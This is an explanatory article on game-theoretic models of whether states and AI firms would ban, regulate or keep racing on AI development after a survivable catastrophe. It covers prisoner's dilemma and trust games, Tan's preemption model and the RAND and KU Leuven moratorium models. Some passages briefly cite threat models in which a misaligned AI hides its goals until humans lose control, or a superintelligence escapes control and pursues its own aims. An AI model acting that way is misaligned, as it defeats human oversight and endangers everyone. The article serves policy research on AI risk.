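# Would states and firms restrain or ban AI development after a catastrophe? Game-theoretic models

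## The question, the possible outcomes and the games used to study them

Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic. If humanity survived, governments and AI companies would have to choose between banning further development, carrying on as before, and letting development continue under binding rules. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, is one way to work out which of these outcomes would last.

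After a catastrophe, a government might sincerely want to stop developing AI but continue because it expects a rival to continue. The blog post *Will AI be banned* asks roughly whether the survivors would settle on a blanket ban, business as usual, or something in between. Most of the formal literature addresses the slightly different question of whether the prospect of a catastrophe restrains players before one happens, so its results need some adjustment before they apply to the aftermath.

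### Three outcomes and two kinds of disaster

A ban halts development with no end date, while a moratorium halts it until a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a moratorium in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute's statement would prohibit developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every economically relevant domain) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports going ahead. The draft treaty text in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is closer to a ban. Each party would have to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce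 superintelligence, each party would also have to refrain from anything that materially advances toward it.

Intermediate regulation covers every outcome in which development continues under binding rules on speed, safety or deployment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an existing example. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI.

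Continued development, called racing in the models, means that the players keep advancing AI at full speed. In a recent case close to this, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, said they had paused work over safety concerns, and according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), they resumed it after adding new safeguards. The example is imperfect because safeguards are a form of restraint (any choice to develop more slowly or more safely than one could). But the companies chose the safeguards themselves and can drop them.

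A disaster is survivable if the players can still make choices afterwards, and terminal if it ends the game. A terminal disaster leaves nobody to ban anything, so it can influence behaviour only beforehand, when people fear it. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about terminal disasters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* breaks the book's argument into steps. One is that the first lethal failure is final. Another is that a system with the wrong goals hides them until humans have lost control, so no usable warning comes first. Anyone who accepts both steps will think that survivable disasters come mainly from weaker systems.

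Whether a disaster is terminal also depends on who the players are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. The disaster ends the game for the firms, but a government that outlived them would still have a decision to make, as would any company that wanted to replace them.

The losses from a catastrophe that players have survived are the same whatever they do next. These losses lower every payoff by the same amount, so a strictly rational player ignores them when comparing options. However terrible the catastrophe was, it makes stopping more attractive than racing only if it changes something about the choices still to come.

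### A ban as a two-by-two game

In one example, the players are two rival states after such a disaster. Each has two strategies, to stop or to race, and chooses without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is overall for a player.

Suppose that, before counting the risk of another disaster, a state gets 10 if it races alone, 6 if both stop, 4 if both race, and 0 if it stops while its rival races. The winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first state to build the technology is than the second if no disaster occurs, is then 10. Another disaster would reduce each state's payoff by 10, and the chance of one is 20% if one state races and 30% if both do. A lone racer therefore expects 10 − 2 = 8, the state it leaves behind expects 0 − 2 = −2, and two racers expect 4 − 3 = 1 each. These numbers are made up, and only their order matters for a single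 round. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B stops, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by stopping. Racing is A's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had kept to a ban.

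A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint racing is the only one here. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which has four payoffs ordered T > R > P > S: T (temptation) for racing while the rival stops, R (reward) for joint restraint, P (punishment) for joint racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) for stopping alone. People who think a ban is hopeless usually have this table in mind, and the informal tables in *Will AI be banned* have the same structure.

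Now let the states take the next disaster more seriously, and change nothing except its cost.

| Cost of the next disaster | T | R | P | S | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 1 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | −5 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 50 | 0 | 6 | −11 | −10 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

At a cost of 30, the states are in a trust game, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. It has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. If its rival keeps to a ban, a state gets 6 by keeping to it too and 4 by cheating. If its rival races, a state gets −5 by racing and −6 by holding back. The remaining reason to race is doubt about the rival, so each state needs to know what the other is doing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence has this structure, and that cooperation between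 states is therefore strategically sound.

At a cost of 50, stopping is the dominant strategy, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. Neither state needs to trust the other, because each does better by stopping alone (−10) than by joining the race (−11).

That last step rests on an assumption that is easy to miss: the second racer adds danger of its own, raising the risk from 20% to 30%. The model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND, an American policy research organisation, lacks this feature. Two countries pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. A country on the slower path beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

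(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game when the inequality runs the other way. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the switch comes at c = 2. Yet no value of c, however large, makes stopping dominant. Once the rival accelerates, c falls due anyway, and a country that accelerates as well at least lifts its odds of being first from 25% to 50%.

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* varies the chance of doom instead. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when the probability of doom reaches 1/(1 + k), or 10% when doom is nine times as bad. The basic version counts only the winner's system as dangerous, so stopping is the best choice whatever the rival does only if doom is certain. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that this changes if a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom. Whether fear can ever make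 a state stop alone therefore depends on how much risk one more developer adds.

A verbal description of a situation rarely settles which payoff table applies. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model match a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. It matched each of the 604 risks involving several actors to about three games on average. The instructions were deliberately inclusive, which inflates that number, but the ambiguity still looks real. Two analysts can agree on every fact about an AI race and still disagree about which game it is, because they weigh the outcomes differently.

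### Repeated play

States keep or break a ban month after month, and that gives each of them something to threaten. Suppose both stop, and each announces that after a single breach it will race for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a state puts on a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. Keeping the ban yields R every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it yields T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the ban is at least as good when

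δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the condition is δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 1) = 2/7, or about 0.29. A state with δ = 0.5 gets 6/0.5 = 12 from keeping the ban and 8 + 1 = 9 from breaking it, so it keeps the ban. A state with δ = 0.2 gets 7.5 from keeping the ban and 8.25 from breaking it, so it cheats. The threat of punishment is credible because once both states race, neither gains by stopping alone.

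Fudenberg and Koh find that the same logic holds for firms that can change speed at any moment. Pacing means advancing capability no faster than safety work. As long as the chance of disaster per unit of time stays below a certain ceiling, the threat of racing later can sustain pacing if and only if permanent pacing gives each firm at least as high a payoff as it would get if all firms raced.

When the game is repeated, a disaster can also help a ban without changing the type of game. If the loss from the next disaster rises from 10 to 15, T falls to 7 and P to −0.5. The table is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the required discount factor drops from 0.29 to 1/7.5, about 0.13, because cheating is less tempting and the punishment for it is worse.

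The threat of punishment fails if both states know which round is the last. They will race in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards, and knowing this, they will race in the round before, and so on back to the first. An unknown end date avoids this, but the discount factor then has to include the chance that another round comes. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI, as they define it, arrives once and ends the game. In their repeated version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is less likely to arrive in a given round. Suppose a state would put a weight of 0.9 on a next round that was sure to come, and treats whatever follows the finish as the same either way. With a 10% chance per round that the race finishes, δ is 0.81 and the ban in the example holds. With a 70% chance, δ is 0.27 and the ban fails. The threat therefore weakens as the technology gets closer, which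 is presumably when a ban would matter most.

### How a disaster already survived enters a model

Because past losses cancel out, a survived disaster can affect the next decision only by changing a quantity on which that decision depends. These models include five quantities that it could change.

- It can raise the perceived cost of the next disaster, as in the step from 10 to 30 above. Roussel and colleagues rest their case for a moratorium on this quantity and derive the thresholds at which stopping pays. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supplies a caveat. In a race where each player moves early only because a rival might move first, a cost that falls on everyone alike drops out of the equilibrium condition, and its size deters nobody. A shared loss deters a player that can help to prevent it.
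- It can change the perceived probability. In the example, cost and probability enter only as a product, so tripling the chances of disaster to 60% and 90% does the same as tripling the cost. The change could go either way, though. Engineers who find the fault and fix it may conclude that a repeat has become less likely.
- The winner's advantage can move. If racing alone were worth 7 instead of 10 before counting the risk, T would fall from 8 to 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust game with no added fear at all. A disaster that exposed the leading systems as unreliable might have this effect. One that displayed their military power might do the opposite.
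- So can the ability to monitor and punish. If a breach goes unanswered for k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At δ = 0.8 the ban in the example survives a delay of five rounds and collapses at six. A disaster could open data centres to inspectors, or it could wreck the relations on which inspection depends.
- Finally, the players themselves can change. A disaster might bankrupt a leading firm, or bring a government into a contest that had been private. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to shrink the room for a moratorium, but they infer this from an earlier model and do not derive it in their own.

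### States and firms

The same disaster can have different payoffs for states and firms. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted any of society's losses. A real firm also cannot lose more than everything it has. A disaster that is a loss of 50 to a state might therefore be a loss of only 10 to the firm that causes it, which in the example is enough to change a player's best choice from stopping whatever its rival does to racing whatever its rival does. But states have more to lose from coming second, since a rival's lead may threaten their security as well as their income.

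States and firms also differ in who can compel them. A government can change the payoffs of the firms under its jurisdiction. If the first table describes a game between two companies, the state could impose a fine of 4 on any company that races. Racing against a rival that stops would then yield 4, less than the 6 from stopping, and racing against a rival that races would yield −3, less than the −2 from stopping. Both companies would stop, even though neither fears a disaster more than before. This requires the state to be able and willing to catch companies that race.

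No comparable authority governs two great powers. They can agree on penalties but have to impose them on each other, so a treaty between them lasts only while keeping it is a best response for both. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that guides its companies. Roussel and colleagues do the same but list this simplification among their model's limitations, because governments are also players in domestic politics. A ruling party facing an election may make a choice that its country, modelled as one rational player, would not.

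## The case that development continues even after a catastrophe

People who expect AI development to continue after a catastrophe can accept that the survivors would all remain frightened and still argue that each would have a reason to keep building. In the simplest version of the argument, the reason is that someone else might be building in secret. A formal version by the finance researcher David Tan does not depend on secrecy, and in it the size of the feared disaster does not affect the race to develop AI.

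### Secret development

In a personal blog post from around the time of OpenAI's o3 model, the author goes through the possible responses that survivors of a catastrophe might settle on. In the author's scenario, companies do the bare minimum on safety before the catastrophe, because a company that does nothing risks a government shutting it down and one that does a lot falls behind on features. The bare minimum fails, humanity survives, and rival factions have to decide what to allow.

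The author considers a ban on all computers, then treats a ban on AI alone as essentially the same game with a smaller prize. A faction that secretly develops the technology while the others abstain gets ahead economically and militarily, and one that abstains while the others develop it falls behind. If everyone develops it secretly, the world needs some other arrangement to avoid the next catastrophe. The author concludes that secret development is the dominant strategy and that neither ban will happen. A ban on AI would also be hard to enforce. Training a model takes a huge data centre, but a finished one can run on a laptop, and a copy hidden on a single memory card could undo the ban.

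The table does not quite support that conclusion, because the post never ranks the last outcome against falling behind. If another catastrophe would be worse for a faction than falling behind, its best response to a rival's secret programme is to abstain, so secret development is no longer dominant. If each faction would still like to be the only developer, the game is chicken. The conclusion therefore also requires that joining a dangerous race be better than losing it. In the earlier example, that was true when the loss from the next disaster was 10 or 30, but not when it was 50.

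The same author thinks that countries could keep to a ban on energy-efficient chips. A country that gave up such chips could still run advanced AI, with a larger electricity bill, and other countries could tell what it was doing from its electricity use. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so other countries could find a factory that broke the ban and shut it down or destroy it. The main danger is that one country improves its chips for so long that nobody can catch up. A country gains less at first from breaking a chip ban than from breaking a ban on AI, and its rivals notice sooner. Both differences make restraint easier to sustain in a repeated game. The tables therefore support limits on hardware at least as much as they support free development.

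In a note since added at the top of the post, the author favours stopping AGI research or, failing that, using AGI to prevent any later use of it. The note leaves the tables unchanged, so the post now contains both a hope for a halt and an argument that a halt would fail.

### Pausing as a bad bet

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, argues more generally that no rational, self-preserving player can choose to pause, even though its author takes the risk of extinction very seriously. According to the essay, a pause would need four things that are all missing: a game that never ends, a way to check compliance, a rational case for pausing, and a kind of uncertainty that favours caution.

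In repeated games, the threat of later punishment sustains restraint. That threat may fail in the race to superintelligence, which may have a threshold beyond which the leader's advantage reinforces itself and everyone else gives up. A player that crosses the threshold has no later round to worry about, and if it crosses in secret, its rivals may find out too late to respond.

The essay overstates this by requiring a positive probability that the game goes on for ever, which repeated games do not need. In the earlier grim-trigger example, the race had a 10% chance of finishing in each round, so it was certain to finish eventually, and the ban still held. A better argument is that a player can end this game by cheating. If a state can win outright in the same round that it breaks the ban, the threat of later punishment cannot deter it. If winning takes many rounds, its rivals have time to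 respond, provided they notice the breach.

The essay argues that pausing is irrational using minimax regret, a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. An action's regret is how much less it yielded than the best action would have. The rule picks the action whose worst regret is smallest. In a made-up example, the status quo is worth 10 to a state, sole control of superintelligence is worth 1,000, and cheating leaves the state with −50 if its rivals catch it. A state that pauses when cheating would have worked has a regret of 990, while a state that cheats and is caught has a regret of 60. A state following the rule would therefore cheat, however likely it was to be caught, because the rule ignores probabilities.

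A commenter on the essay objected that the AIs themselves might win, leaving every country and every person worse off. A cheat would then lose along with everyone else, and a pause would give people time to improve the odds. If a cheat's own system could cause a disaster with a payoff of −10,000 while its rival pauses, the worst regret from cheating is 10,010, and the same rule recommends pausing instead.

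The author conceded that the model assumes winning is worth something, and replied that a state could not tell whether a pausing rival was using its computers for safety research or to cheat, and that a pause would favour the most reckless developers. These are serious worries about enforcing a pause, but they do not show that pausing is dominated, meaning that another option is better whatever the rival does. In the essay, the author tentatively suggests entangling American and Chinese AI development so that no country crosses the threshold alone.

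The point about uncertainty rests on a companion essay. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that years without a catastrophe cannot settle how likely one is, because people who expect doom and people who expect safety both predicted those uneventful years. Both views make the evidence about equally likely, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is about 1. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe therefore stays at about 10%.

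A survived catastrophe would be the kind of evidence that the essay says is missing. If it was ten times as likely on the pessimistic view as on the optimistic one, the odds of the pessimistic view would rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. One commenter thinks that even this concedes too much, since ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and geopolitics already bears on the risk. The author answers that people who disagree about the mechanism can read the same event in opposite ways. After a catastrophe, one side could still see proof of danger and the other proof that the world can recover. But the claim that evidence cannot change anyone's mind is much weaker once such a disaster has happened.

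*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion by comparing AI with other coordination failures. It lists five conditions that together make a failure structural: several independent players, choices that harm others, defection as the dominant strategy, a better outcome for all under joint restraint, and difficult enforcement. Dasdan finds all five in AI development and rates it as harder to govern than nuclear weapons, partly because civilian and military uses are inseparable and entry is cheaper. His main real-world evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons.

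The comparison with nuclear weapons gives reasons to expect restraint to be difficult, but the five conditions can't establish whether a catastrophe would change anything, because one of them, dominance, is the assumption that each player does better by racing. The drone war is also weak evidence about a shared disaster, because an AI catastrophe could harm the side that caused it, whereas drones mainly harm the enemy.

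### A race in which the disaster cancels out

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives the advantage of racing from the players' payoffs. Two states are developing AGI, and each can deploy it at any time. The first to deploy is the leader, the other is the follower, and deployment ends the game. The model has five quantities:

- V is the economic value of a working AGI.
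- S is the follower's share of that value. Tan expects it to be close to zero, because the leader would dominate the follower militarily and economically.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.
- π is the probability that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended.
- D is the loss to each player if the system is misaligned and causes a global disaster.

The probability of alignment, π, grows with the time τ that the players have spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. The returns to research diminish, so if the first period of research raises π to 80%, a second period of the same length raises it to only 96%.

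The leader and the follower then expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both formulas contain the same term, −(1 − π)D. The follower gains no protection by holding back, since a disaster caused by the leader is global. The players race when leading is better than following, and the expected disaster drops out of that comparison. Setting L equal to F gives the preemption threshold, the value of AGI above which each player would rather be first:

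V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

A player that only wanted to know whether deployment was worthwhile would compare L with zero. That gives the survival threshold, which does depend on D:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose that I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8. The preemption threshold is 1/0.8 = 1.25 whatever the disaster would cost. The survival threshold is (1 + 0.2 × 20)/0.8 = 6.25 when D is 20, and 26.25 when D is 100. For any V between the two thresholds, the leader expects a loss from deploying, but a smaller loss than it would expect as the follower. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A more terrible disaster makes the region wider by raising its upper end and leaving the lower end where it was. (The paper writes the width as V_P − V_S, which has the wrong sign, but the result holds for V_S − V_P.)

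At V = 4, for example, a disaster cost of 20 gives the leader −1.8 and the follower −4. At a cost of 100, they get −17.8 and −20. Both are far worse off, but the leader's payoff is still 2.2 higher, so a player that must either lead or follow will choose to lead in both cases.

Tan also calculates when a planner who cared about both players would deploy. The planner counts the disaster once for each player, which puts the threshold at 11.25 when D is 20. So even a player that waits until it expects to profit deploys too early for the two players' combined interests.

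The paper contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff. Nuclear deterrence differs from the suicide region in what a player gets by waiting. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. It strikes first only if it expects to do better than that, so the threshold for striking rises with the cost of nuclear war. In the AGI race, a state that waits expects its rival to deploy and expose it to the disaster anyway.

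### The saviour premium and warning shots

So far both players have been equally good at safety. In practice, a developer may think that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. With S at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the loss that a player expects to prevent by deploying before a less careful rival, and it grows with D. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 78%, the premium is 0.4 when D is 20, and the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.75. When D is 100, the premium is 2 and the threshold is below zero, so the player would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first.

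A player only has to believe that it is the safer one, and both players can believe this at once. In such a race, the people who most fear a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan interprets the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI this way, since each has justified taking part by pointing to the dangers of leaving AI development to others.

This is why Tan doubts that warning shots, survivable disasters that might change how people judge the risk, would lead to restraint. His examples are a trading system that crashes the financial markets, a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals, and a new pathogen designed with an openly available model. Even if such an event convinced everyone that D is larger than they had thought, D would still cancel for players that consider themselves as safe as their rivals, and for those that consider themselves safer,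 a larger D would speed up the race. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that a greater threat of extinction can make people more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. He thinks a warning shot could still work if it led governments to change the payoffs, by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize.

Under these formulas, a warning shot could have more effect than this suggests, because a disaster can also change what players believe about π. That probability does not cancel out when leading is compared with following, since the leader wins the prize only if its system works. With V = 4, I = 1 and S = 0, leading stops being better than following once π falls below 25%, whatever the value of D. A catastrophe that pushed both sides' estimates of π below 25% could therefore stop this race without any new law, but one that lowered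 them from 80% to 50% could not.

The saviour premium can also turn negative, because a developer whose system had just caused a catastrophe might conclude that its rival was safer. If it then put its own chance at 78% and its rival's at 80%, with D at 100, its preemption threshold would rise to about 3.8. But its rival would have more reason to hurry, so the race might continue with the rival in the lead.

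### If the rival might wait too

The cancellation result compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Tan does not work out a full payoff table, but his formulas supply most of it. If both players wait, nobody pays for deployment and no disaster happens, so each gets 0, which is also his benchmark for the survival threshold. If both rush to deploy, suppose each has an even chance of being first. At V = 4 and D = 20, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's listed first.

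| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −4, −1.8 |
| **A deploys** | −1.8, −4 | −2.9, −2.9 |

If B deploys, A does better by trying to deploy first (−2.9) than by waiting (−4), which is Tan's result. But if B waits, A does better by waiting too (0) than by deploying (−1.8), so this is a trust game.

The same holds throughout the suicide region. Below V = 1.25, each player does better by waiting, whatever the rival does. Between 1.25 and 6.25, the players are in a trust game. Between 6.25 and 11.25, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone leader expects a profit even though both players would be better off if both waited. Above 11.25, even the planner would deploy.

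Fear of a larger disaster can then remove the temptation to deploy alone. At V = 8 and D = 20, deploying against a rival that waits yields 1.4, so waiting is not an equilibrium in a single round. If D rises to 100, the same move yields −14.6. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, as in the earlier example when the loss from the next disaster rose from 10 to 30. Each player still can't be sure how its rival will behave.

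Waiting together may also be worth more than zero. If the players used the time to raise π from 80% to 96%, and V stayed at 4, the leader would expect 2.04 and the follower −0.8, a net gain for the pair. That would be a reason for a moratorium until safety research has caught up, although the players would still have to settle who goes first.

Tan avoids the trust game by assuming that the race is already under way. Abraham and colleagues let each country choose whether to accelerate, but Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This removes the column in which B waits and leaves only the comparison between −4 and −2.9. The pessimistic result therefore depends as much on what each player expects of the other as on the cancellation of D.

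The assumption that a rival will deploy regardless of what others do is sometimes reasonable. The rival may be about to deploy a finished system. It may be unable to see whether anyone else has stopped, so that stopping cannot influence it. It may also value AGI so highly, or fear disaster so little, that it would deploy even if everyone else waited. With more than two players, one such developer is enough for the assumption to hold. Tan argues that D also cancels in a race with many players, and having more players makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead regardless.

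The assumption is harder to defend if a catastrophe has interrupted the race. Suppose both governments have shut down their largest data centres in the emergency. Each would then have to start accelerating again, and at V = 4 neither gains by starting unless it expects the other to start too. Tan accepts that a player would return to the survival threshold and put safety first if it were confident that its rival would be technically unable to deploy for a long time. He also cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which two firms in a patent race both delay when the technology is risky enough. Tan takes the acceleration by the United States and China in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with his model, but it fits the bad equilibrium of a trust game equally well.

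The cancellation also requires that a disaster hurt a player equally whether it leads or follows. One country can be more exposed than the other, as long as each country's exposure is the same in both roles. Equal losses are most plausible when the disaster is terminal. Survivable disasters may well fall hardest on whoever deployed the system, through local damage, lawsuits or public anger. If a player lost 25 from a disaster as the leader and 15 as the follower, the difference of 10 would raise the preemption threshold in the example from 1.25 to 3.75.

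Tan's game ends at the first deployment, so it doesn't cover what happens after a survived catastrophe. Studying the aftermath requires a new game that uses whatever values of V, π and D the survivors now believe in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect more than one such round. It argues that catastrophic risks can materialise at different stages, including long after the first AGI, and that a later, more powerful system may be misaligned even if the first one was not. The leader's prize would then be worth less than V, because winning the first race would leave the leader exposed to later disasters. Later rounds would also give the survivors a chance to respond to a breach, which they don't have in Tan's game.

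## The case that a catastrophe makes a moratorium self-interested

A catastrophe could convince a state that racing is against its own interest by making the next disaster look worse. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, enough fear makes joint restraint possible. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, enough fear can make a state stop even when it expects its rival to race.

The argument depends on whom an AI system harms when it escapes control. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by Roussel's group at the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls this harm a public cost, because a superintelligence outside human control threatens the state that built it as well as the rival. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, harms the enemy, and the danger to the attacker comes from retaliation. The essay therefore rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built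 the atomic bomb. The project's scientists understood their weapon well, and its dangers were external, whereas a superintelligence could be as capable as its makers had hoped and still pursue goals of its own.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also risks war between great powers and the undermining of liberal democracy. They derive both risks from the assumptions behind the race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first.

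### How far fear goes in RAND's model

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI, and both lose c if either accelerates. As before, arriving first is worth A = 10, arriving second is worth B = 2, and a country on the baseline path has a chance x = 0.25 of beating an accelerating rival. One country's expected payoffs are as follows.

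| What the country does | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Stays on baseline, as its rival does | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates, as its rival does | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Stays on baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

At c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, so the country gains 0.25 × 8 = 2 and loses 1. At c = 3, it loses more than it gains by accelerating. A catastrophe that raised c from 1 to 3 would therefore turn the dilemma into a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

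Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium at any c, but a higher c reduces the trust that a country needs. The payoffs imply, although Abraham and colleagues don't draw this out, that the baseline path is the better bet whenever the chance that the rival will also take it exceeds

(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

That is two-thirds at c = 3, one-half at c = 4 and one-fifth at c = 10. After a bad enough catastrophe, a country could reasonably restrain itself even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

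A catastrophe could also work through money earned along the way. In their repeated version, Abraham and colleagues let the countries profit from unfinished technology until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Let g be how much more a country earns per round on the baseline path than by accelerating, when its rival is on the baseline path. If each country has to commit to one speed for the whole race, joint restraint is stable when

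((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < g.

With c = 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, g has to exceed only 0.11, but if the chance is 50%, it has to exceed 1. After a disaster, customers and insurers might well avoid developers known for cutting corners, which would raise g. So a country could come to prefer the careful path even if it feared the next disaster no more than before, provided AGI was unlikely to arrive soon.

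Abraham and colleagues mention survivable accidents only among their limitations, where they say minor ones could cause a public backlash and shrink the first-mover advantage. In the example with c = 1, the prisoner's dilemma would end only if the backlash cut A − B from 8 to below 4.

They are pessimistic about the present, and conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger and knows that the other side knows it too. This is a judgement about the real values of A, B, x and c, which the model doesn't estimate. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as signs that rivals can coordinate this way, since adversaries accepted restraint in both cases because they recognised a shared danger.

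A newer RAND model has a more pessimistic baseline. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a single round, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike all make this outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

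### From a race between laboratories to a choice between states

Roussel and colleagues build on a much older model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system works. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

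With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5 if no team knows any team's capability, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance is 67%, because a team that sees a close rival takes more risk. But in this model a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival, so the teams have little reason to stop.

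Roussel and colleagues change the model of Armstrong and colleagues by giving two states a plain choice between pausing and racing, by making victory a matter of probability, and by letting a disaster be worse than defeat. Their model has five quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leading state is ahead of the other, which they call the laggard. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely.
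- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins.
- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

The 15% is less well supported than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Those answers concern AI in general, not how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

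If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With σ = 0.1, that is 50% for equal states and 88% when Δ is 0.2. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Here B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times, which takes an equal state from a 50% chance to 82%. State i's expected payoff against state j is then

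P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

C appears in both halves of the formula because a state suffers from a rival's catastrophe as much as from its own. The equivalent term cancelled out in Tan's model, but it doesn't here because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning with a safe system.

### Equal rivals

The formulas give two thresholds for each state. Let P now be the chance that the state in question wins when both make the same choice. It pauses in response to a pause if

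C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it pauses even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Applying these to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds, which Roussel and colleagues plot as curves. The numbers from here on are calculated from their formulas and don't appear in their paper.

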